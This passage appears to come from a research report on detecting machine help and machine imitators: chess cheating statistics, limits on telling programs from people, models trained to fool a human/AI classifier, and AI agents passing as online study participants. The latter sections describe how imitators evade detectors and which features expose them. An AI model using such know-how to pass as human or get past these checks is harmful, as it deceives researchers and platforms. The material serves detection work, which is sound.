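The observer can check for most of these faults before using the classifier on real accounts. Testing the effect of payment, for instance, requires only a few dozen volunteers who play some sessions for money and others for free, in random order.

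## Detecting occasional machine help: the case of chess

The classifiers described so far label a whole record as human or machine. In chess, the usual suspicion is that a person chose most of the moves and took the rest from an engine, a program that calculates the best move in a position.

Chess is the best-developed case of this problem because its choices are easy to score. Haaf and colleagues had to estimate what each poker hand was worth, but a chess engine can value every legal move. Engines also play far better than any person. On the Elo scale, the standard measure of strength, a good club player is rated about 1600, a world-championship contender about 2800, and the engine Stockfish 16 about 3544. Researchers also have millions of tournament moves by players with known ratings.

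A player judged to have cheated can lose an online account or, at in-person events, a career. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for fair-play violations. Chessdom (2025) reports that a grandmaster was banned for three years and lost the title, although that case began with a phone found at the event rather than with statistics.

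The big chess websites have not published the details of their detection methods, as Oxera's *Depiction of Computer move?* points out. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed the best-documented method, which the International Chess Federation (FIDE) uses.

### How people and engines choose differently

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, used over 3.5 million moves to compare people with engines. The main human sample came from 208 tournaments held between 2010 and 2012. An engine evaluated each position in pawns, where +1.00 is an advantage worth one extra pawn. A move's error was the value it lost compared with the engine's preferred move.

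People made larger errors when either side had a larger advantage. Engines' errors also grew, but much less, and when an engine was ahead its average error hardly grew.

The human pattern has two possible explanations. People may judge differences in proportion to what is already at stake, as shoppers do when they care about saving $5 on a cheap item but not on an expensive one. Or they may be taking sensible risks, because a mistake lowers the expected score less when one side is already winning. A well-designed program would take sensible risks too, so if the second explanation is right, the pattern is less useful for telling people from programs.

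Regan and colleagues tested this with games between players whose ratings differed by 150 points. In such games, the stronger player has even chances when about a pawn behind by Stockfish's count. If errors depended on the chance of winning, players should have been most accurate around that point. They were still most accurate when the position itself was level, which favours the first explanation.

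The second difference is that, in positions of equal value, people scored 2–3% less when they were about to move than when their opponent was. The player to move has the first chance to blunder, and large mistakes made up about 4% of human moves. Engines rarely blunder, and the effect was nearly absent in their games. But an observer couldn't use it to judge one person, because even 41,000 moves from about 1,200 games leave a margin of error of 3 percentage points, by the researchers' rough estimate.

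The study also covered "freestyle" tournaments from 2005 to 2008, in which people consulted engines freely but made the final choice themselves. These teams steered towards forcing positions, where only one move is good, almost as much as people playing alone and much more than engines playing alone. Their games were also shorter than games between engines, with about 6 analysed moves per game after move 60, compared with about 30.

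The teams still played very well. Their moves had an estimated rating of 3106, compared with 2985 for the engines of the time, though the gap shrinks to 56 points without the moves after move 60. So a person can get a lot of help from a machine and still play in a human style. An observer would take these teams for unaided humans if he looked only for human preferences, or for engines if he looked only at the quality of the moves.

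### Regan's model

Regan's method tests whether a player finds more engine moves than someone with their rating should. Like the random utility model, it gives better options a higher probability. But Regan (2026), in *Chess Research and Public Interests*, reports that the usual formula does not work for chess. Regan's formula instead makes each move's probability a power of the best move's probability:

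p(move) = p(best)^E, where E = exp((δ/s)^c)

Here δ is how much worse the move is than the best one. The sensitivity s measures how well a player notices small differences in value (lower is better), and the consistency c measures how well the player avoids large mistakes (higher is better). The examples below leave out the full model's third parameter, which is related to how deeply the player thinks.

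Regan fitted these parameters at each rating level from 1025 to 2825, in steps of 25 points, using in-person games from 2010 to 2019 between players of nearly equal rating. A player's rating therefore determines the parameters, which determine a probability for every legal move.

Suppose two players both have c = 0.5, while s is 0.1 for the stronger player and 0.2 for the weaker one. They face a position with three legal moves.

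| Move | Stronger player | Weaker player |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 65% | 57% |
| 0.1 pawns worse | 31% | 32% |
| 0.4 pawns worse | 4% | 10% |

If the other two moves lost three and four pawns instead, the stronger player would find the best move 98% of the time and the weaker one 94%, so matching the engine in such a position is almost no evidence of help. A raw count of moves that match the engine's is therefore misleading, especially for players who like forcing positions.

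The observer adds up the probabilities of the best move over all the positions to get the expected number of matches, then calculates a z-score:

z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

If p is the probability of a match in one position, the variance of the number of matches is the sum of p × (1 − p) over all positions, and the standard deviation is its square root. Over 270 positions like the one in the table, the weaker player should match the engine about 155 times, with a standard deviation of 8.1. If the player matches it 180 times, z is about 3.1.

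The result depends heavily on the rating being right. Suppose the stronger player has improved since their last tournaments but still has the weaker player's rating. They will match the engine about 175 times without help, giving an average z of 2.5. Regan lists the delay in updating ratings after the pandemic among the problems to deal with, and it probably affects children most because they improve fastest.

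The full method produces three z-scores. The first is based on how often the player's moves match the engine's first choice, the second also counts moves of equal value, and the third is based on the average value lost. The method also gives an "intrinsic performance rating", the rating that best fits the quality of the moves. This rating can be imprecise even for a whole tournament. From 18 games each at Montreal in 1979, Regan estimates 2625 ± 155 for Anatoly Karpov and 2730 ± 185 for Mikhail Tal, both former world champions.

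### What a high z-score means

If the moves were independent and the model correct, an honest player would get a z-score above 3 about once in 740 tests and above 4 about once in 32,000. But moves in the same game, like poker hands in one session, are not independent. One good plan can make the next several moves easy to find.

Regan corrects the z-scores for correlation between moves after calculating them. Suppose a game has 30 counted moves and any two have a correlation of just 0.01. The variance rises by 29%, by the formula given earlier for choices within a session. An uncorrected z of 4 then becomes 3.5, and the chance of such a score rises from about 1 in 32,000 to about 1 in 5,000.

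The probability that a player with a given z-score cheated also depends on the base rate of cheating. Regan (2026), in *Doing Science Faithfully*, gives the example of z = 3.54, which an honest player would reach about once in 5,000 tries. Regan estimates that between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 5,000 players cheat in person, and between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50 online. The table gives the share of players with this z-score who would be cheating at each of these base rates.

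| Setting and base rate | If every cheat scores this high | If one cheat in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| In person, 1 in 10,000 | 33% | 5% |
| In person, 1 in 5,000 | 50% | 9% |
| Online, 1 in 200 | 96% | 71% |
| Online, 1 in 50 | 99% | 91% |

The same score could justify action against an online player but be very weak evidence against a player in a tournament hall, unless that player was already under suspicion for another reason.

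Testing more players produces more high scores by chance. Among 10,000 honest players with one z-score each, about 13 or 14 would score above 3, and there is a 27% chance that at least one would score above 4. Regan calls this the "look-elsewhere effect", a term from physics. An observer judging one player's high score has to count all the players who could have attracted attention.

In 2023, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik publicly suggested that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura's score of 45.5 points out of 46 in online blitz games was too improbable to be honest. But a very strong player who plays thousands of games against weaker opponents will have some remarkable winning runs. According to Turk and Polson, Chess.com generated nearly 2,000 reports on Nakamura's games and found no cheating. They also cite a statistical analysis that put the probability of his innocence at about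 99.6%.

It is easy to make the same mistake with a single game. During a round-five game at the 2026 Candidates tournament, people remarked that the winner was matching Stockfish 18 on every move. Regan got the same result with Stockfish 18 and with another engine, Reckless, but had not yet fully calibrated the model for either.

A perfect match like this is weak evidence of cheating. If a game has 25 counted moves and each has an 80% chance of matching the engine's choice, a perfect score will occur about once in 260 games. Strong players play thousands of games a year, so some of their games will match perfectly. An accuser who tries several engines or search depths until one agrees with every move will find even more perfect matches.

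Analysing only some of a player's moves can also mislead. At the 2024 World Senior Team Championship, players rated 2000 to 2200 had an intrinsic performance rating of about 3235 on moves they made within ten seconds, but about 1460 on moves that took them five to ten minutes. The quick moves were presumably the obvious ones. An analysis of only those moves would make honest club players appear stronger than the world champion.

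### How chess authorities use the scores

*Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) describes two stages that FIDE recognises, an automatic screening and a full test. Regan does not intend the screening as a basis for judgment. It scores each player on a scale where 50 is normal for their rating and the standard deviation is 5. According to *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, a score of 65 is an amber alert, 70 is orange and 75 is red, or 3, 4 and 5 standard deviations above normal. An analyst has to run the full test by hand, which Regan chose to prevent a rush to judgment.

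Under FIDE's *FPL Regulations 2024* (2024), a z-score above an official threshold in the full test creates a presumption of cheating, which the player has to rebut if FIDE brings a case. In other cases, FIDE has to prove the offence to the "comfortable satisfaction" of an investigative panel, which means more than a balance of probability but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

Turk and Polson report that the threshold used in practice is a z-score of around 4. Using Regan's base rates for in-person chess, 76% to 86% of players above 4 would be cheating if every cheat scored that high. If only one cheat in ten did, the figure would be 24% to 39%. A z-score of 4 from routine screening therefore seems too weak to justify a presumption of guilt by itself. It would be much stronger evidence if an official had already seen the player behaving suspiciously. The presumption is also hard to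 rebut, because innocent players can rarely prove how they found their moves.

### When the totals look honest

The total number of engine matches doesn't show which positions they occurred in. A player who finds the engine's move in easy positions and misses it in hard ones can have the same total as a player who does the opposite. Turk and Polson prove that the z-score for engine matches stays the same if the good and bad moves in a game change places while the positions remain fixed.

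Their alternative uses the order of events. For each move, they record the difficulty of the position and the quality of the move, then calculate a "signed area" that measures whether changes in one tend to come before changes in the other:

area = ½ × the sum of (previous difficulty × current quality − current difficulty × previous quality)

Suppose a game has four positions, of which only the second is hard, so the difficulties are 0, 1, 0 and 0. The player makes one unusual move, and the other moves have a quality of 0.

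| Unusual move | Quality of the four moves | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A bad move in the hard position | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| A good move just after it | 0, 0, 1, 0 | +0.5 |
| A good move just before it | 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 |
| A good move in the hard position | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

Turk and Polson calculate six such areas, one for each pair among difficulty, quality, time and the running count of engine matches. They measure how far each game's areas are from those of honest games and combine the results across games in an e-process. They can check the e-process after every game without increasing the risk of a false alarm.

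The method was tested on simulated games of 40 moves. Honest players played worse in harder positions, while assisted players got engine-quality moves just after the hardest positions. When half the moves were assisted, the AUC from a single game was 0.78. Over a match of 40 games, the share of assisted players that the e-process caught depended strongly on how much help they had.

| Assisted moves per game | Players caught in 40 games |
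|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | almost none |
| 8 | 15% |
| 12 | 79% |
| 20 | 100% |

Detection was therefore weak until somewhere between a fifth and a third of the moves came from the engine. With the threshold set to allow at most 1% false alarms, the method flagged none of 400 simulated honest players.

Turk and Polson also simulated honest games at roughly the accuracy of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player, then rearranged the moves so that the best ones fell in the positions that signal assistance. The total number of engine matches stayed the same, so the z-score had an AUC of exactly 0.50. The signed areas had an AUC of 0.75, and the e-process detected 61% of these players within 40 games.

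But the order-sensitive features did not replace the totals. In another simulation, some players got a little help on every move, while others had totals that looked honest but suspicious timing.

| Type of help | AUC from totals | AUC from signed areas | AUC from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little on every move | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Honest totals, suspicious timing | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Turk and Polson recommend using both, which seems sensible. But these players are all simulated, and the simulation builds in the signal the method looks for. Regan's data on thinking time support the assumption about honest players, since people played much worse on the moves they found hard enough to think about for a long time. No comparable data support the assumption that machine help improves the move after a hard position.

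A person who asks an engine about a hard position would normally play its answer in that same position. The last row of the four-move example shows that a good move there adds nothing to the area between difficulty and quality. One of the other five areas might register the move, but they added almost nothing in the simulation. With moderate assistance, the area between difficulty and quality gave an AUC of 0.619 alone, and all six areas together gave 0.624. The method has not been tested on real games with known assistance, so its detection rates describe only the simulated cheats.

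An observer can use where good moves occur without assuming any delay. Regan describes an additional test using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a predicted probability and what happened. Suppose the model gives a player an 80% chance of matching the engine in one position and 20% in another, and the player matches it once. If the match is in the easy position, the squared gaps add up to 0.08. If it is in the hard one, they add up to 1.28. The Brier score can therefore differ greatly even when the number of matches is the same.

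So this other test might detect a player whom Turk and Polson call invisible to Regan's z-score. So far, Regan has found it neither stronger nor weaker than the original tests. Both approaches still look for moves an engine would prefer, so they may not detect a program that learned from human games.

### How much a few moves can change

The difficulty of detecting light assistance would matter less if such assistance did little harm. Keren measured its benefit in games between two copies of Stockfish, each set to play at a rating of 1500. A much stronger version could choose a limited number of moves for White. Each average score comes from a million games, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

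| Assisted moves per game | White's average score | Approximate rating advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 10 points |
| One | 0.71 | 150 points |
| Two | 0.82 | 265 points |

The rating advantages follow from the standard Elo formula. One assisted move was worth about as much as a substantial difference in skill. The gain depended on which move was assisted, because most moves have little effect on the result. Even five assisted moves at random moments raised the average score only to 0.585.

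People would probably gain less than engines, because they are more likely to lose an advantage later. Keren compared the engine games with human games on Lichess at a similar rating and found that people scored about 0.08 less from equally good positions. Subtracting this gives an estimated score of 0.63 for a person with one assisted move, equivalent to about 90 rating points. This is a rough correction, not an experiment with human players.

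One assisted move per game adds little to the z-score, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a game has 34 counted moves and the player has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each. The number of matches per game then has a standard deviation of about 2.9. If the player would have found the assisted move only 20% of the time, the help adds an average of 0.8 matches per game. The z-score would take about 210 games to reach 4 on average, but the player would benefit from the help starting with the first game.

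Occasional help might be easier to detect from a player's results than from their moves alone. When an honest player improves, their results and the quality of their moves should rise together. With one assisted move per game, results could rise by 90 to 150 rating points while the overall quality of the moves hardly changed. An observer could look for this gap by comparing a player's results with their intrinsic performance rating, which is estimated from the quality of their moves.

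The comparison would need a long record, though. The margin of error was 155 points for Karpov's 18 games and would shrink to about 50 over 170 games. Lucky players would show the same gap for a while, and some honest players may show it because they are better at finding the move that matters most.

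## When the machine is built to imitate human choices

Every detection method so far relies on some difference between a program's choices and people's. An imitator is built to remove those differences. The more it removes, the less reliably any test can tell the program from a person, and a simple formula gives the upper limit on how well a test can do.

### The limit on any test

The formula uses the total variation distance, which measures how differently people and a program produce records. For each record that could occur, the observer takes the gap between the two probabilities, ignoring its sign, then adds up all the gaps and halves the total:

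distance = ½ × the sum of |P(record if program) − P(record if person)|

The distance is 0 if people and the program produce every record equally often, and 1 if no record could come from both.

Suppose a record is equally likely to come from a person or a program. The best possible test picks whichever is more likely to have produced that record. The larger of two probabilities is half their sum plus half the gap between them, so the larger probabilities add up to 1 + distance over all records. Since each source has a prior probability of one half:

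highest possible accuracy = (1 + distance) / 2

In the earlier poker example, a program enters 45% of hands and a person 20%. For a single hand the distance is 0.25, so no test can be right more than 62.5% of the time. For 30 hands the distance is 0.87 and the limit is 93%.

Whatever the base rate, the detection rate can exceed the false-alarm rate by at most the distance. If the distance is 0.3, an observer who catches 80% of programs must also flag at least 50% of people.

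If an imitator's records had exactly the same distribution as people's, the distance between the two distributions would be 0 and every test would flag equal shares of people and programs. To remain undetectable, the imitator would have to match people's distribution in every situation the observer can create, including new games, unusual stakes and questions that depend on earlier answers. Otherwise the observer could look for a situation where the imitator fails.

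### Why matching single choices is not enough

Suppose people choose X and Y equally often but repeat their previous choice 80% of the time. A program that chooses by coin flip is indistinguishable from a person on any single choice, but after 21 choices, an observer who counts repeats can tell the two apart about 93% of the time.

A better imitator would also repeat 80% of its choices. But suppose the human average comes from half of people repeating 70% of the time and half repeating 90%. Over 400 choices, each person's repeat rate will be close to 70% or 90%, while the imitator's will be close to 80%. The observer will correctly tell the two apart about 99% of the time. The imitator has to reproduce the differences between people as well as their averages.

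Small errors can also add up. Suppose that after any possible history, the distance between the imitator's next choice and a person's is at most e. Then the distance between whole records of n choices is at most 1 − (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001 and 100 choices, every test must be less than 55% accurate. With e = 0.01, the limit rises to 82%, though the real distance may be much smaller than the bound. For example, if people choose X 50% of the time and the imitator 51%, with every choice independent, the best accuracy after 100 choices is about 54%.

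The imitator's error has to stay small after its own choices, not just after choices people made. A few odd choices can lead it into situations that are rare in human records, where it may have learned little about what people do.

### How human-like is Centaur?

Centaur is the best-known attempt to imitate human choices across many tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) made it from Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B and describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text, including the instructions and what 60,092 participants saw and chose, and trained the model to predict the choices.

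Centaur predicted the choices of participants held out from its training better than specialised psychological models did in all but one experiment. Its average fit is equivalent to giving each person's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It also predicted better than Llama in an experiment with a new cover story, one with an extra option, and a test of logical reasoning, which its training did not cover.

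These tests gave Centaur a real person's earlier choices and asked for the next one, but an imitator has to produce the whole series itself. Binz and colleagues tested this harder case on three tasks. In the horizon task, where players choose between two slot machines and have either one or six free choices left, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people 52.8, with a standard deviation of 2.9 for both. They count these averages as equivalent because the difference is clearly less than 3 points. If the scores follow bell curves, the best test for telling Centaur from a person by one player's score would be right about 59% of the time. In another task, Centaur's runs reproduced the range of learning strategies found among people, rather than just the average.

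Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, were less impressed by Centaur's own choices. To illustrate the problem, they describe a rule that predicts a player will repeat the last choice. If someone plays machine X 55 times and then Y 45 times, the rule correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, but a program that followed the rule would never switch machines.

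In one of their tests, the better of two slot machines became the worse one after 50 plays. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but it adapted less when it played by itself. In some runs it never left the machine it started with, and in others it seemed to switch at random. The comparison data for this task came from a simulated learner rather than people, so the result is stronger evidence of a gap between predicting choices and making them than of a difference between Centaur and people.

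The other two tests did use human data. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have more choices left, but Centaur did not reproduce this effect. Binz and colleagues had reported humanlike exploration in the same task, but they compared scores and a fitted measure of exploration, while Namazova and colleagues compared how often players chose the better machine as the game went on. An imitator could match people on the first two measures but not the third. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, which was not in its training data, Centaur made many more errors than people, both by sticking to an old rule and by abandoning a correct one.

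Another criticism is that Centaur makes too little use of instructions. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) took the four tasks on which it had predicted people best and replaced the instructions with an order to always answer J. Centaur still predicted the recorded choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and on two of them it did so even when given only the earlier choices. It predicted best with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent.

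Unusual instructions might expose an imitator, because a person told always to press J would presumably do so. Liu and Ding's experiment did not test what Centaur would do if it received that instruction at the start and made every choice itself. The records it used came from people who had never received the instruction, and continuing the pattern was the best way to predict their choices.

Centaur can also be too capable. O'Grady (2025), in a news article for *Science*, reports critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds at superhuman speed. The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* finds "wildly implausible behaviour" under simple changes to experiments. An observer could include such changes in a test, provided people have taken the same test.

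Some objections may be serious for a theory of the mind but matter less to an observer who has only a record of choices and has to judge by outputs. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a test based only on outputs may treat a system that thinks and one that does not as equivalent.

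Centaur's developers do not seem to have replied directly to these critics. They had not answered questions about Liu and Ding's results when Live Science published *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) come closest to a reply in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They compiled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, and found that Centaur's training improved its predictions on unseen tasks by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This answers the charge that Centaur only memorised its training tasks, but it is again a test of prediction, so Namazova and colleagues' main objection still stands.

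### Chess programs that learn from people

The Maia project trains chess programs to choose the moves people choose rather than the best ones. According to Keren, these programs predict human moves at various skill levels, and later work models the habits of individual players. Allie, another program trained on human games, also models how long people think before moving.

A program that predicts people's moves well may still not play like a person. If people rarely choose any particular blunder in a position, a program that always plays the most popular move will make almost no blunders. A program that chooses moves in proportion to their popularity could blunder as often as people do but still fail to follow a plan from one move to the next as a person would.

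A humanlike program could pass Regan's test, which compares a player's moves with those expected at the player's rating. If the program plays every game on an account, the rating will settle at the program's own strength, and the number of moves that match an engine's choices will look normal. But if someone rated 1500 uses a humanlike program that plays at 2000, the moves will be too good for the rating, which the test's z-score would detect.

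Keren suggests that models of human play can also help detectors by providing a baseline for people in general or for a particular player. But if the baseline comes from the same model that an imitator uses, the imitator would look perfectly typical.

### Training programs to pass the test

Rmus and colleagues also tested imitators with the three-task classifier described earlier. Its training data came from people and ordinary models, and included nothing from Centaur or the newly trained imitators.

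The researchers trained five open models, from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Action training taught a model to predict each human choice in a task. Feature training added a penalty for differing from people on features of the whole run, such as the win-stay rate:

penalty = the sum over features of ((value in the run − human average) / human standard deviation)²

The fool rate is the share of a program's runs that the classifier labels human. Rmus and colleagues measured it on the training task with the same features used in training, on the training task with features that the penalty had left out, and on a different task. The table gives the average over the five models, with the range in brackets.

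| Program | Same task and features | Same task, other features | Different task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action training | 42% (27.5–52.5%) | 34% (13–52%) | 17% (11–26%) |
| Feature training | 66% (45–90.5%) | 39% (22–59%) | 20% (10–31%) |
| Centaur | 44% | 43% | not reported |

None of the ordinary models exceeded 20%. Centaur did about as well as the models with action training, although it had learned from a broad collection of experiments rather than from the people in this study. It was closest to people in information sampling and furthest in card sorting, where Namazova and colleagues also found too many errors.

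Feature training lost most of its advantage when the classifier used features that the training had not targeted, and the models' fool rate fell from 66% to 39%. Centaur's fool rate hardly changed under the same switch, so the other features were probably not much better at detecting machines in general. The fall therefore suggests that the feature-trained models had learned to match particular measurements more than to choose as people do.

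Larger models did not consistently have higher fool rates. With feature training, the fool rate was 74% for the smallest model, 45% for the second largest and 90.5% for the largest. That was the highest rate of the five models, even though the largest model's feature averages were the furthest from people's. For the second-largest model, feature training gave a slightly lower fool rate than action training. The table includes only one trained version of each size, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

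### What the fool rates mean

The paper does not report how often real people passed as human, so it is hard to say what a good fool rate would be. If people passed less than two-thirds of the time, as the earlier rough estimate implies, the models with feature training were already doing about as well as people. The largest model, at 90.5%, would have passed more often than people did, which could itself help identify it as a machine.

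A classifier retrained on the imitators might catch more of them, since the lower fool rates on the other features suggest that detectable differences remained. Rmus and colleagues did not try this, so the 66% figure comes from testing a program that had adapted to the test against a classifier that had not been retrained on it. Total variation distance would still limit how well a retrained classifier could do, but nobody has measured that distance for these imitators.

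The penalty may also have made the runs too alike, because it is smallest when every run is exactly average and does not reward the differences that exist between people. The paper's "energy distance" compares the whole spread of features as well as their averages. If people's features follow bell curves, runs that all equalled the human average would have an energy distance of 0.47 on one feature and more on several. The models with feature training averaged 0.14, so their runs did vary. But two independent features with the right averages and only half the human spread would also give about 0.14, so the runs may still have varied too little.

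On the features left out of the penalty, the average energy distance was 0.40 after feature training and 0.30 after action training. By this measure, the models behaved less like humans on those features after feature training than after action training. Two of the five models account for most of the difference.

The tasks were also too short to reveal much about lasting habits. Suppose people repeat their previous choice 60% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between individuals, while every run of an imitator has a true rate of 60%. Over ten choices, chance alone spreads the imitator's observed rates by about 16 points, so they look almost as varied as people's. Over 200 choices, the imitator's spread falls to 3.5 points, while people's stays above 15.

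The imitation experiments cover only three text tasks, so the imitators might do better or worse in a long game against opponents who adapt to them.

### Agents posing as study participants

Online experiments pay participants whom the researchers never meet, so a participant could have an AI agent do the study instead. *CogArena* cites evidence that agents can sign up for studies, pass the questions meant to catch careless participants, and submit plausible answers, and that current methods do not detect them.

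In its own experiments, such agents reproduced some human patterns without special training. Besides showing the moral preferences and cooperation already described, they told fraudulent emails from real ones better than chance in 90% of testable sessions. But even in sessions that passed every completion check, the agents reproduced only 40% of the testable human patterns. None responded faster when the direction of moving dots was clearer, possibly because they received still screenshots.

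Timing was a better clue. Agents took up to about twelve times as long as people to respond, mainly because the model had to process a screenshot each time. They also rarely varied their speed as people do, for example by answering easy questions faster than hard ones. The researchers looked for seven such patterns and found them in only 30 of 217 testable cases. But they had switched off the response deadlines, and faster models will reduce the delay. *CogArena* also cites early evidence that agents can reproduce the distribution of human response times.

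Ordinary assistant models may be getting less human-like in their choices. Binz and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it made them worse at predicting human choices. The loss grew from 0.02 standard deviations in the Qwen2 models to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Giving models a participant's age, nationality and other details hardly improved predictions of that person's choices. These are small average effects on prediction, so they don't show that any one agent would be easy to detect.

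Undetected agents can distort a study's results. If 60% of people cooperate in a game and a tenth of the participants are agents that always cooperate, the researchers will measure a cooperation rate of 64%. Removing everyone who looks unusual would also distort the results, by making people look more alike than they are. Undetected agents also make detection harder, because a classifier trained on their records as "human" will learn to accept similar agents.

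### What the observer can still do

The imitation experiments support changing the task more than any other option, because fool rates fell to 20% or less on average when the models faced a task they had not trained on. Rmus and colleagues suggest generating new tasks automatically. Each new task would still need its own human baseline, and estimating a 5% false-alarm rate to within 2 percentage points takes about 450 people. Each use of a secret task also exposes it to more people. Passing the new task would not show who had made the earlier choices, because a poker player could complete it personally and then let the program resume playing poker.

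An observer who can't change the task can keep some features secret. This might have helped against the models with feature training, which did much worse on features they had not trained on. But an operator with many accounts can learn something from seeing which accounts the site bans, so a secret feature may not stay useful for long. Secrecy would also do little against a program like Centaur, whose fool rate was almost the same on both sets of features.

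Checking for too little spread works better on groups of accounts than on individuals. In the example with 200 choices, an account with a repeat rate of exactly 60% is only about four times as likely to be the imitator as a person, because many people are close to average too. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, testing single accounts would catch about 22% of the imitator's accounts. If the observer suspects that one operator runs five accounts, a test of how closely their repeat rates agree could catch 95% of the imitator's groups while wrongly flagging about 3% of groups of five unrelated people. The operator could avoid this by giving each account different habits, and friends who learned from the same strategy guide might be wrongly flagged.

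Longer records help with all of these tests, as long as the program's choices still differ in some way from a human's. They can reveal lasting habits and how an account adapts when conditions change, which short tasks largely miss. But the program keeps playing, and perhaps winning, while the observer collects the choices.

If a machine's choices match a human's completely, only other evidence can tell them apart, such as response times, connection records, identity checks and supervised sessions. Each can mislead. A slow reply may come from a poor connection or a disability, and an identity check shows who owns an account, not who chooses the moves. A supervised session is stronger evidence, but it costs much more, and some honest people will play worse when watched.

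People who differ from the average are most at risk of being wrongly flagged. A test that flags anyone more than 1.96 standard deviations from the human average on some feature would flag 5% of people overall, but about 32% of a minority group whose average is 1.5 standard deviations higher. It would flag an imitator centred on the human average, with half the human spread, only about once in 10,000 runs. Lowering the threshold to catch the imitator would flag even more of the minority but hardly any more imitators. An observer therefore needs to know the false-alarm rates for children, older people, experts and people with relevant medical conditions. Flagged people also need a way to appeal that doesn't depend on choosing like everyone else.
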